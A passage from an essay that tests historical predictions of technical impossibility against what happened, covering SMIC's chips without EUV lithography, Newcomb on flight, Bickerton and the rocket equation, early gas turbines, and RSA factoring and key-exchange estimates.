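| Quadruple patterning | 18 nm | 19 nm | Lowest wiring layer, at 32.5 nm, and the transistors' fins, at about 32 nm |

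The lowest wiring layer is too fine for double patterning even in theory. Its lines alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nanometres in width, which Ahmad and Wagner interpret as a sign of quadruple patterning. The second layer, at 38 nanometres, is at the practical limit of double patterning. In the N6 chip the closest wires were about 40 nanometres apart, so TSMC did not need quadruple patterning there.

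N+3 holds 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for N6. Each figure is a fixed weighted average calculated from the sizes of two standard circuits, a simple logic gate and a small storage element. Both processes place neighbouring transistor gates 57 nanometres apart, so the whole difference comes from the height of the rows that hold the transistors, which is 228 nanometres on N+3 and 240 on N6. The ratio of these heights, 1.053, is also the ratio of the two densities.

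SMIC shortened the rows only partly by printing finer lines. It also put the electrical contact for each gate directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC does not do on N6, and gave each transistor only two fins, the thin ridges that carry the current. N6 has a two-fin version too, but it also has a three-fin version for circuits that must run fast. Ahmad and Wagner found no three-fin version in the Huawei chip.

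Huawei's chips do not perform as well as Apple's despite their density. Apple's low-power processor core does integer arithmetic 20 percent faster than Huawei's best core and draws 1 watt, compared with 4.5 for Huawei's. Only part of that gap is due to the lack of EUV machines, since Apple also has better core designs.

Ahmad and Wagner measured a few slices and call the smallest dimensions approximate, but an error of a nanometre or two would not change which technique each layer needs. The bigger gap in the evidence is yield and cost, which no teardown can reveal. After examining the Bitcoin miner, TechInsights said it could not even identify which machines had made the chip.

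### Denser than N6 and six years behind

SemiAnalysis announced its findings by comparing SMIC's 32.5-nanometre wiring with the 36-nanometre wiring in Intel's newest products. Ahmad and Wagner themselves call this comparison true but selective, partly because Intel moves power lines to the back of the chip and so doesn't need to pack the front as tightly. A columnist for TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* wrote that TechInsights had put SMIC four years behind in 2023 and now put it six years behind, so he could not see why anyone called this a significant advance.

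Each firm has a reason to criticise the other. SemiAnalysis had just opened a teardown laboratory to compete with TechInsights, and advertised it in the same article. But both readings can be correct. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) had found N+3 significantly less dense than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. TSMC began 5-nanometre production in 2020, so in mid-2026 SMIC was still short of the density TSMC had reached about six years earlier.

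Huawei's phones illustrate the delay. Until late 2020 the company was one of TSMC's largest customers and among the first to use its 5-nanometre process, for a phone processor called the Kirin 9000. Five years later, Huawei's best phone processor was made with a coarser process.

Predictions that the EUV ban would keep SMIC behind TSMC have held up much better than predictions that it would cap what SMIC could make. SMIC matched the density of TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV, so the ban did not stop it at any level that experts had confidently named. Meanwhile, TSMC moved on to 2-nanometre chips, and the gap between the two companies grew.

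### Scoring the predictions

The table sets the main dated predictions about SMIC against the evidence available in late 2026.

| Year | Source | Prediction | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Khan and Flynn | The EUV ban will keep China from going beyond 7 nm for the foreseeable future | Held, if N+3 counts as a 7-nm process |
| 2022 | Woz Ahmed | 7 nm is the theoretical limit of DUV | Wrong as theory; roughly right about production |
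| 2022 | Aim of the US controls | China will stay at 14 nm or coarser | False when made |
| 2023 | Dick James | SMIC can reach 5 nm and perhaps 3 nm, at a penalty | Not yet reached |
| 2023 | Gina Raimondo | There is no evidence of 7-nm production at scale | Overtaken in about a year |
| 2024 | Alan Estevez | SMIC's 7-nm yields are low | Probably right at the time |
| 2024 | Christophe Fouquet | China is 10 to 15 years behind | Too long for chips; about right for machines |
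| 2026 | AI Futures Project | Without EUV, China cannot effectively go below 7 nm | Open |

The accuracy of Fouquet's figure of 10 to 15 years depends on whether it is applied to chips or to the machines that make them. Fouquet heads ASML, which makes the machines. SMIC's chips have trailed TSMC's by four to six years, so the figure greatly overstates the gap in chips. China's lithography machines are much further behind. The Financial Times compared the most advanced one in testing with a model that ASML released in 2008.

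Only the 5-nanometre level is still in dispute. The AI Futures Project says that SMIC has been trying to reach it but has apparently not achieved a viable yield. Ahmad and Wagner, however, worked out what a successor to N+3 might look like. If SMIC cut the height of its rows from 228 to 198 nanometres and the distance between gates from 57 to 54, density would rise by a factor of 1.22 to 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, matching TSMC's 5-nanometre process. Intel has already spaced gates about that closely without EUV, though SMIC would also have to use quadruple patterning on more layers. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible by itself, but that combining them would be harder than anything SMIC has done so far. A later version with power lines on the back of the chip could reach 163.6 million, but at a far higher cost than SMIC's competitors face.

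None of these calculations reaches a physical limit. Anyone who now predicts that SMIC will never make 5-nanometre chips is assuming that money or patience will run out, and the Chinese government has shown a good deal of both.

### Stacking circuits instead of shrinking them

Huawei also plans to stack more transistors on top of each other, using a technique it calls LogicFolding. Engineers split one block of logic between two or more thin chips and bond these face to face, with connections so fine that they work like another layer of wiring. Moving signals along wires takes much of the time and energy in a modern processor, so the shorter wires in this design let it run faster without smaller transistors. Huawei wants to raise the speed of its best phone core from 2.75 gigahertz to about 5 by 2031. According to Ahmad and Wagner, it has chips running at 3.1 and 3.39 gigahertz in its laboratories,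 and the figures for later years are targets.

Huawei also forecasts a density of 215 million transistors per square millimetre by 2030 and 295 million by 2031, and claims that this will match other chipmakers' most advanced processes. It counts the transistors in all the stacked layers over the same area. Two layers of N+3 would come to about 227 million, so in theory the 2030 target needs no finer printing.

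Other companies can stack layers too. When Ahmad and Wagner applied Huawei's way of counting to an AMD processor due in 2026, they got 460 million. Stacking may well give Huawei good products, but it will not close the gap with companies that stack denser layers. Stacking also requires new design software, which American export rules prevent Huawei from buying, though researchers at Peking University have built a prototype.

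### Building the missing machines

China's other answer to the ban is to make its own lithography machines. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported in July 2026 that a Shanghai company had begun producing immersion DUV machines. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. The government-owned firm dates from 2023 and has absorbed teams from two earlier Chinese efforts. It planned to build about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML expected to ship 130 immersion machines in 2026 and planned to raise its capacity by 30 percent in 2027, so 20 Chinese machines would equal only about 12 percent of ASML's output. China has been importing more than twice that many DUV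 machines a year.

The machines reportedly print 28-nanometre-class features in one exposure and could reach 7 nanometres with multipatterning. Nobody has published their speed or alignment error (overlay), the two figures that matter most for multipatterning. JP Morgan's analysts wrote that production depends on "yield, overlay, throughput and reliability over thousands of wafer runs". Many critical parts still come from Japan, and Luke James blames their late delivery for the low output in 2026. China also depends on foreign photoresist, as its own producers supply less than 1 percent of what its DUV machines use, according to the AI Futures Project.

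A month before the news broke, the AI Futures Project forecast that China's domestic immersion machines would reach large-scale 7-nanometre production in the mid-2030s. It based the timeline on ASML's history. The industry took 30 years to get from the first DUV research machine in 1988 to TSMC's 7-nanometre chips in 2018. Adding 30 years to 2002, when China founded its first lithography company, gives 2032. Other starting points gave dates up to 2038. The same method put commercial EUV production between 2037 and 2044.

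The July news of five machines awaiting tests does not disprove this forecast, which concerned large-scale production of 7-nanometre chips. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the news as an embarrassment for the forecast, but its headline misquoted the earliest date, which was 2032. The forecast's main weakness is that its method relies on a single company, ASML, which had to find out what worked. The forecasters acknowledge this, giving the example of ASML's early attempts to make EUV light from xenon before it settled on tin, which Chinese engineers can use from the start.

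Analysts at the bank UBS expect China to produce immersion machines in high volume much sooner, within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since a factory can turn out many machines before chipmakers use them for 7-nanometre chips. Customers have been reluctant to use domestic lithography machines in the past. A Chinese chip executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no manufacturer had "ever dared" to switch one on in its factory. But since the end of 2025, Beijing has required chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, so Aishengna will have buyers even if its machines are poor.

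EUV is much further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had built a machine that produces EUV light, partly from second-hand ASML components. People on the project said building it would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees. This suggests a ban on machines may not work well, because it can't cover what former employees know. The Chinese government wants the machine to produce chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

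In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a separate 15-watt EUV light source. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported that 90 percent of its components were Chinese and that the company expected to need another three to five years to commercialise it. ASML's production sources deliver about 600 watts. Resist needs a certain dose of light, so the Shanghai source would take roughly 40 times as long to expose a wafer. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names long-term stability as a second major obstacle for the Shanghai design. TechInsights dismissed an earlier Chinese source as "little more than a lightbulb". A light source is also only one part of a lithography machine.

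The specialists interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade, and UBS agrees. Ahn Jin-ho, who works on EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that Beijing publicises prototypes partly to persuade Washington that the export controls are pointless.

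## Aircraft, rockets and engines said to need a new material, fuel or supplier

Unlike chipmakers who ran into a predicted limit, the first aviators and rocket builders had nothing to sell. Eminent scientists told them their machines would not work until someone discovered a new metal, force or fuel. Several of these scientists gave their reasoning in enough detail for readers to see which step was wrong.

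### Newcomb's new metal

In September 1901 the American astronomer Simon Newcomb wrote in *Is the Airship Coming?*, published in McClure's Magazine, that a machine able to carry even one man through the air "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". He said a sheet of the metal twenty metres square and a millimetre thick would have to be as stiff as a board and weigh no more than a ton, and that the metal would have to be strong enough to make a powerful, light engine.

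Newcomb reached this conclusion by considering what happens when a flying machine is enlarged. Doubling every dimension multiplies the weight by eight but the wing area by only four, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. He expected engine power to rise more than fourfold but less than eightfold, so it would also grow more slowly than the weight. He inferred that the first successful flyer would be the smallest one possible, made by a watchmaker, and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He thought the animal kingdom supported this, since most fliers are insects and the condor reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal.

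The scaling argument is sound but incomplete, because lift grows with the square of speed as well as with wing area. The doubled machine can still fly if it goes 1.41 times as fast (the square root of two), but that takes more power. If drag stays the same fraction of weight, the doubled machine needs about 11 times the power (8 × 1.41), or 41 percent more per kilogram of machine. At some size, the best available engine will be too weak. Newcomb had good grounds for believing that such a size existed, but he assumed that it was too small to carry a man. Calculating it required figures for the power and weight of engines and the lift of wings, and his article has none.

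Wilbur and Orville Wright measured the lift of small wings in a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901. On 17 December 1903 they flew a machine that weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, had 47 square metres of wing and used an engine of about 12 horsepower.

The Wrights' design also explains why nobody needed the new metal. Newcomb's sheet has a volume of 0.4 cubic metres, so at one ton its density would be about 2.5 tonnes per cubic metre, close to the 2.7 of aluminium, which was already on sale. No metal could make so thin a sheet stiff, but an aeroplane doesn't need a stiff sheet. The Wrights stretched cotton cloth over wooden ribs and joined two wings, one above the other, with struts and wires, so that the pair resisted bending as a bridge does.

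Newcomb published another objection in The Independent eight weeks before the Wrights flew. In the passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024), he asked how the pilot would stop. He argued that speed alone holds the machine up, so it begins to fall as soon as it slows, and that tilting the wing more steeply only adds resistance. Once the pilot stops, he wrote, "he falls a dead mass". Pilots in fact land by tilting the wing more steeply just above the ground. The added resistance slows the aircraft, which is almost on the ground by the time the wing can no longer support it. Newcomb also imagined speeds of several hundred feet per second, whereas the Wrights' machine flew at about 45.

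He thought it quite likely that people in the twentieth century would find natural forces that could carry them between continents faster than a bird, according to a line from the same article quoted by Today in Science History. But he claimed that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could do it, and in his most famous sentence he declared this as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be.

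Newcomb had been more careful in 1901, when he pointed out that mathematicians could prove it impossible to square the circle, whereas with inventions the distinction between the possible and the impossible "is not clear". The proof about the circle covers every construction the rules allow, but Newcomb had considered a few kinds of flying machine and wrote as if he had ruled out all of them.

After the Wrights succeeded, Newcomb made the smaller claim that an aeroplane could not carry a passenger as well as a pilot, according to the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, whose collection of failed predictions Arsov (2025) transcribes at length in *Quotes*. The Wrights carried a passenger in 1908. In 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* asked what Newcomb, who had died in 1909, would have said about a journey of that length in a machine that needed no new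 force or material. According to the article, the aeroplane had a future where speed mattered more than cost. Newcomb had doubted that flying would be quicker or cheaper than the train, and he was right about cost, at least, for a long time.

### Bickerton's missing energy

In 1926 the chemist A. W. Bickerton called the idea of shooting at the Moon "basically impossible", arguing that explosives had too little energy. A projectile needs a speed of 7 miles (11.2 kilometres) a second to escape the Earth's gravity. Bickerton calculated that one gram moving at that speed has 15,180 calories of energy, while a gram of nitroglycerine, "our most violent explosive", releases less than 1,500. He concluded that the explosive had only a tenth of the energy it needed to escape, even with nothing to carry.

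Both numbers are about right. Clarke objected that rocket builders would not choose nitroglycerine, since kerosene burned with liquid oxygen releases more energy per gram. He was right, but using kerosene would not have changed Bickerton's answer. Even hydrogen burned with oxygen, the most energetic combination in common use, releases less than 4,000 calories per gram, about a quarter of what Bickerton required, so every chemical rocket fails his test.

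Clarke's other objection, the decisive one, is that a rocket can burn its fuel close to the Earth and leave it behind, whereas Bickerton assumed that the fuel had to escape along with the payload. If a gram of nitroglycerine has a tenth of the energy that a gram of payload needs to escape, then ten grams or more can launch one gram. The question is then how much fuel a rocket needs, and whether anyone can build one large enough to carry it.

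Robert Goddard, an American physicist, had already worked on that question. In the last section of a 1919 treatise, he calculated the smallest mass that could raise one pound to an "infinite" altitude, according to Wooster Physicists' *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes*. The following year a New York Times editorial denied that a rocket could work in a vacuum, as if it had to push against air rather than its own exhaust. In March 1926, the year of Bickerton's paper, Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which flew for 2.5 seconds and rose 12.5 metres.

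### The rocket equation

Suppose that a rocket throws out a small amount of gas amounting to one thousandth of its mass. Because momentum is conserved, the rocket gains one thousandth of the speed at which the gas leaves it. The next kilogram of gas has a slightly lighter rocket to push, so it adds slightly more speed. Adding up all these small gains gives the rocket equation, which the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published in 1903:

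speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Solving for the masses gives

starting mass / final mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

where e is about 2.718. The left-hand side is the mass ratio. For an escape speed of 11.2 kilometres a second, it depends on the exhaust speed as follows.

| Exhaust speed | Typical of | Calculation | Mass ratio | Propellant as share of starting mass |
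|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 km/s | Early liquid-fuelled rockets | e^4.48 | 88 | 98.9% |
| 3.0 km/s | Kerosene and liquid oxygen | e^3.73 | 42 | 97.6% |
| 4.4 km/s | Liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen | e^2.55 | 13 | 92.2% |

Exhaust speed is in the exponent, so a modest increase saves a great deal of mass. Raising it from 2.5 to 4.4 kilometres a second cuts the rocket's mass to about a seventh. Real rockets need somewhat more propellant than the table shows, because gravity and air resistance slow them on the way up.

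Even nitroglycerine passes this test. If all its 1,500 calories per gram went into the motion of the exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. The mass ratio would be 24, so the rocket would burn 23 kilograms of explosive for each kilogram that escaped. That is more than the minimum of ten kilograms because the exhaust carries off over half the energy.

Similarly, Time's *Interplanetary Travel* included a calculation that a 100-ton spaceship would need nearly 8,000 tons of petrol and liquid oxygen. That is a mass ratio of about 81, which implies an exhaust speed of roughly 2.5 kilometres a second. The magazine reported, with some sarcasm, that enthusiasts considered their energy problem solved because a few pounds of uranium 235 would be enough, although nobody knew how to turn it into a propellant. The rockets that took astronauts to the Moon in 1969 used kerosene, hydrogen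 and other chemical fuels.

### Why rockets have stages

A mass ratio of 42 leaves 2.4 percent of the starting mass for the tanks, engines and payload together, and nobody can build tanks and engines that light. If they more realistically make up 8 percent of each loaded rocket before its payload is added, a kerosene rocket with no payload would have a mass ratio of 12.5 and could reach only 3.0 × ln 12.5, or 7.6 kilometres a second. A bigger rocket would go no faster, because its tanks and engines would grow in proportion.

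Engineers get round this by stacking several rockets and dropping each one when it is empty, so the later engines don't have to push empty tanks. Tsiolkovsky described the idea in his 1929 essay "Cosmic Rocket Trains", collected in *Works on Rocket Technology* (Tsiolkovsky, 1947). The starting masses below use the same assumptions, with each stage supplying an equal share of the 11.2 kilometres a second.

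| Stages | Starting mass for each tonne of payload |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cannot reach escape speed |
| 2 | 152 tonnes |
| 3 | 86 tonnes |
| 4 | 74 tonnes |

In a three-stage rocket, each stage must supply 3.73 kilometres a second, which takes a mass ratio of e^(3.73/3.0), or 3.47. A stage with 8 percent structure achieves that if it weighs 3.42 times as much as everything above it. Each stage therefore multiplies the weight above it by 4.42, so the whole rocket weighs 4.42³, or about 86, times as much as its payload.

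As with multipatterning, the limit on a single step still holds, and the extra steps have drawbacks, which for rockets are added mass and complexity. Adding a fourth stage saves much less than adding a third, and each extra engine is one more thing that can fail.

In the example, the first stage burns about 61 of the 86 tonnes of fuel, and by the time it is empty, the rocket has reached only a third of escape speed. The first stage's exhaust never moves fast enough to leave the Earth. The Soviet probe Lunik II, which hit the Moon in 1959, carried a half-ton payload and took off with several hundred tons of kerosene and liquid oxygen. According to Clarke, most of that propellant never rose more than a few miles.

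Landing a crew on the Moon and bringing them home takes far more starting mass. Stopping at the Moon and leaving it again each take a speed change of about 2.4 kilometres a second. With an exhaust speed of 3.0 kilometres a second, that multiplies the starting mass by e^(4.8/3.0), or about 5. Using the engines to stop on returning to Earth would multiply it by another 42, the same factor as for leaving. Letting the atmosphere slow the ship removes nearly all of that factor. Two competent people could therefore calculate masses for a Moon rocket that differed fortyfold only because they assumed different ways of braking.

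Enthusiasts made the opposite mistake and underestimated what was needed. In 1938 the British Interplanetary Society designed a ship to take three people to the Moon for fourteen days and bring them back. Its engineers wanted to show that the trip was affordable, with a take-off mass of no more than 1,000 tons (Long 2013). The Saturn V rocket that launched the first landing in 1969 weighed about 2,900 tonnes, even though its upper stages burned hydrogen.

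### The 200-ton missile

Governments drew the wrong conclusion from the same arithmetic about missiles. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, told the House of Lords that fuel would have to make up more than 90 percent of a very long-range rocket, leaving a negligible payload. He was right about the fuel. A rocket with a range of 3,000 miles has to reach about 5.8 kilometres a second, and with an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometres a second this takes a mass ratio of 10, or 90 percent fuel. But he let his listeners conclude that the weapon was impracticable, which depended on the payload. The rocket would hardly be worth the expense with ordinary explosives, but it could be with an atomic bomb, which was first tested two months later.

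In December 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, told a Senate committee that a precise 3,000-mile missile was "impossible for many years" and that Americans could "leave that out of our thinking". The atomic bomb then weighed about five tons. Arthur C. Clarke estimated that a rocket to carry it between continents would have to weigh about 200 tons, against 14 for the German V-2, the largest rocket of the war. By his account the United States virtually abandoned long-range rockets for almost five years, until thermonuclear warheads were expected to weigh a fifth as much as the atomic bomb. The Soviet Union built the large rocket, which flew as a missile in August 1957 and put the first satellite into orbit two months later.

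Bush was not obviously wrong about the date, since twelve years can reasonably count as "many". His advice was worse, because the obstacle was the price of a very large rocket, and one government was willing to pay it. Clarke, a self-described propagandist for space flight, concluded that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. That goes too far, because a history of things people eventually built leaves out the projects they wanted badly and never finished. The missile supports the narrower conclusion that one can't reliably judge what a rival cannot afford without knowing what the rival wants.

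### Gas turbines too heavy to fly

In a gas turbine, a compressor squeezes air into a chamber where fuel burns continuously, and the hot gas spins a turbine that drives the compressor. The remaining energy can turn a shaft or leave as a jet. In the 1930s engineers knew gas turbines mainly from industry, where they drove giant compressors in oil refining. These turbines weighed about 13 pounds per horsepower, and according to the Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *The Northrop Turbodyne (XT37)*, that weight put US Army Air Corps planners off using them in aircraft. Aircraft piston engines weighed little more than one pound per horsepower. At 13 pounds per horsepower, a 1,000-horsepower engine would have weighed more than a loaded fighter of the time.

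People now remember *Investigation of possibilities of gas turbine for marine propulsion* (1940), by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, mostly for its view that gas turbines were too heavy for aeroplanes, but the study was about ships. The US Navy had asked for it after one of its officers sent home an enthusiastic report on Swiss turbines. The committee recommended that the Navy start its own programme, which was consistent with its view on aircraft because ships can carry heavier engines.

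Its error about aircraft was to assume that gas turbines had to be as heavy as the existing ones, which were built to run for years in refineries and had no need to be light. Lithographers later made the same mistake with k1. Some turbine engineers had already recognized that gas turbines could be lighter. Robert Lasley, who had designed steam turbines for the American manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, began obtaining patents on gas turbines for aircraft in 1925.

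The jet engine also changed what an aircraft turbine had to do. Frank Whittle (1945) recalled in a lecture that he began thinking about jet propulsion and gas turbines in 1928, while writing a science thesis as a cadet at the Royal Air Force college. Another eighteen months passed before he thought of using the turbine to produce the jet. Such an engine has no propeller or gearbox, and its useful power rises with the aircraft's speed. At 375 miles an hour, one pound of thrust is exactly one horsepower, so a jet whose thrust equals its weight weighs one pound per horsepower, about the same as a piston engine.

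A German aircraft had flown on a jet engine in August 1939, more than nine months before the committee reported, but the Germans kept the flight secret. Whittle's engine first flew in May 1941, eleven months after the report.

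## Codes said to be unbreakable, or impossible, without a given resource

Cryptographers deliberately claim that their codes cannot be read without a particular resource, because a code is useful only if eavesdroppers lack that resource. It used to be a secret key. Since the 1970s it has often been computing power, and users consider a code safe if breaking it would take more computing than anyone could pay for. Experts have also made such claims about the users of codes, most notably that two people cannot exchange secret messages unless they already share a key.

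Newcomb mistakenly thought he had a proof that flight was impossible. Cryptographers have proved some of their claims, but not that the arithmetic problems used to protect most internet traffic take too long to solve.

### Forty quadrillion years

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised the RSA code in 1977. It works because multiplying two large primes is easy, while recovering them from the product (factoring it) is hard. The recipient publishes the product, and anyone can use it to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the two primes can decrypt it.

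In August 1977 Martin Gardner described the RSA system in his Scientific American column and printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129. Rivest estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years with the best method known and the fastest computers of the day. In April 1994 Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced that they had factored RSA-129 and decrypted the message. About 600 volunteers had lent them computer time over the internet for eight months.

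They used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had devised in 1981. It searches for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the number to be factored. With 1,649, for example, the square of 41 leaves a remainder of 32, and the square of 43 leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product of 41 and 43 leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder. So 1,649 divides 114² − 80², which equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80). The first bracket is 34, which shares the factor 17 with 1,649, and 1,649 is 17 × 97. For RSA-129 the search for useful squares was enormous, but the volunteers could divide it up because each machine could search independently.

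The search took about 5,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is the work done in a year by a computer that carries out a million instructions a second, roughly the speed of a VAX-11/780, a minicomputer that went on sale in 1977. One VAX would have needed 5,000 years, one eight-trillionth of Rivest's estimate. Using many faster computers accounts for only a further factor of 7,500, which cut the time to eight months.

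Later inventors do not deserve credit for the whole eight trillion. The RSA paper, which appeared six months after Gardner's column, included a formula for the work needed by a method that Richard Schroeppel had found:

operations = e^√(ln N × ln ln N)

N is the number to be factored. For RSA-129, ln N is about 295 and ln ln N about 5.69, so the formula gives about 6 × 10^17 operations. At the paper's assumed speed of a million operations a second, that is 19,000 years. A reader could have used the inventors' own formula to cut the famous estimate by a factor of two trillion, without foreseeing any later advances. The volunteers used 5,000 MIPS-years, or 1.6 × 10^17 instructions, about a quarter of the formula's figure.

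### The shrinking quantum computer

Peter Shor of Bell Labs showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Breaking RSA-2048, the usual key today, means factoring a number with 2,048 binary digits (617 decimal digits). Engineers have been estimating for years how large a quantum computer would have to be to do that.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits. Physical qubits are so error-prone that engineers must combine hundreds or thousands of them into one reliable "logical" qubit. The estimates therefore depend on the factoring method, the error-correction method and the quality of the hardware. The qubit-days in the table are the number of physical qubits multiplied by the running time.

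| Date | Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Qubit-days | Hardware assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Fowler and others | About 1 billion | About a day | 1 billion | Flat grid, one error per 1,000 operations |
| 2019 | Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 6.7 million | Same |
| 2025 | Gidney | Under 1 million | About 5 days | 5 million | Same |
| Feb 2026 | *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | A month | 3 million | Same error rate, more distant connections |
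| Oct 2026 | *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 71,000 | Cat qubits with no bit-flips |
| Nov 2026 | *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* | 1 million | 2.66 days | 2.7 million | Gidney's |

Between 2012 and 2025 the assumed hardware hardly changed. Each qubit interacted only with its neighbours and made about one error in a thousand operations. Better methods therefore account for the thousandfold fall in the estimated number of qubits needed, which halved about every 16 months.

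According to *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026), the improvements up to 2019 included cheaper circuits for addition and tables of precomputed results. Gidney's 2025 design replaced arithmetic on one huge number with arithmetic on its remainders after division by many small primes, so the machine has to hold less at any moment. It also packed idle logical qubits more tightly and used a more compact way of making "magic states", the specially prepared qubits that some operations consume. But it cut qubit-days by only about a quarter, so most of the saving in qubits came from running a smaller machine for longer, a trade that anyone building the machine would gladly accept.

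The lowest figures from 2026 assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses LDPC codes, which fit more logical qubits into the same number of physical ones but need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Its figures also depend on hardware speed. With trapped ions, which make fewer errors but run about a thousand times slower, finishing in a month would take 2.7 million qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses a type of qubit that strongly resists bit-flips, one of the two basic kinds of error, and assumes that they never happen. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates a time of 13.5 hours on 51,703 cat qubits with LDPC codes, but still uses a million qubits on Gidney's hardware. The latest estimate is therefore either about 20,000 qubits or about a million, depending on which kind engineers manage to build.

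All of these are calculations. *Is RSA broken?*, an anonymous site that tracks factoring records, lists 21 as the largest number anyone has factored by running Shor's algorithm on a real quantum computer. The claim that some kind of quantum computer is needed has held up better than any estimate of how large it must be.

### Agreeing on a secret in public

Until the 1970s, the sender and recipient of a coded message needed the same secret key, so someone had to deliver it safely beforehand. James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, later recalled that this had seemed obvious to everyone, including him. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report about securing phone calls. It proposed that the recipient add noise to the line while the other person spoke, then subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the speaker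 would need no key.

Everyone had assumed that the recipient played no part in the encryption. By dropping that assumption, Ellis showed in 1970 that secret messages without a shared key were possible in principle. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods by 1974, but GCHQ kept the work secret until 1997.

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had the same idea independently in 1974. In his scheme, one person sends a million puzzles, each of which takes a million steps to solve and contains a different key and serial number. The other person picks one at random, solves it and announces its serial number, and both then have the same key. An eavesdropper does not know which puzzle was picked and has to solve half of them on average, which takes 500 billion steps. The two honest parties need about a million steps each. A referee rejected Merkle's paper in 1975,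 saying experience had shown it was extremely dangerous to send key information in the clear.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a far better method in 1976. Suppose Anna and Ben agree in public on the prime 17 and the base 3.

1. Anna secretly picks 7. She works out 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17, and sends Ben the 11.
2. Ben secretly picks 6. He works out 3⁶ = 729, which leaves 15, and sends Anna the 15.
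3. Anna raises 15 to the power 7 and gets 170,859,375, which leaves 8.
4. Ben raises 11 to the power 6 and gets 1,771,561, which also leaves 8.

Both end up with 8 because both have worked out 3 to the power 42, multiplying the two secret numbers in a different order. An eavesdropper sees 17, 3, 11 and 15, and has to find which power of 3 leaves 11. He can try all the possibilities when the prime is as small as 17, but not when it has 617 digits, and nobody has published a method that would let an ordinary computer find the power in a reasonable time. Anna's calculation with the larger prime still takes only a few thousand multiplications.

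Later designers replaced the multiplication with a rule for combining points on an elliptic curve. The best published attacks on curves are much slower, so 256-bit numbers can match the security of much longer ones.

The new methods are slow, so people normally use them only to agree on a short key for a faster, conventional code. The key no longer has to travel in secret, but Anna still needs somebody to vouch that the 15 came from Ben, since an impostor who can intercept the messages could make one key with her and another with Ben.

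### What the theorems cover

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a proof in 1949 that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Perfect secrecy means that an interceptor who sees the coded message learns nothing about its content. For example, suppose the message has four digits and the key has two. An interceptor can try all 100 keys on the coded message and get at most 100 possible originals. There are 10,000 four-digit messages, so he learns that at least 9,900 of them are not the original.

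A key as long as the message achieves perfect secrecy if it is random and used only once. If the message is 7 3, the key is 5 9, and the sender adds them digit by digit and drops the tens, the coded message is 2 2. Every two-digit message is equally consistent with 2 2, because each has a key that encodes it as 2 2. Soviet agencies reused some key pages in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages.

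Shannon's theorem has not been refuted, but almost nobody follows its requirement in practice. It concerns secrecy against an interceptor with unlimited computing power. Someone who only wants protection from interceptors with finite computers can use a modern code such as AES to encrypt a whole film with a 128-bit key. The theorem therefore ruled out much less than a casual reader might have thought, just as the single-exposure limit in lithography did not rule out finer chips.

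In 1989, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich proved another limit, this one on building a key exchange from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. One-way functions are the simplest ingredient in cryptography, and designers have many candidates for them. The result covers "black-box" constructions, which use the function only by feeding it inputs and reading its outputs. They showed that proving any such key exchange secure would be at least as hard as settling P versus NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

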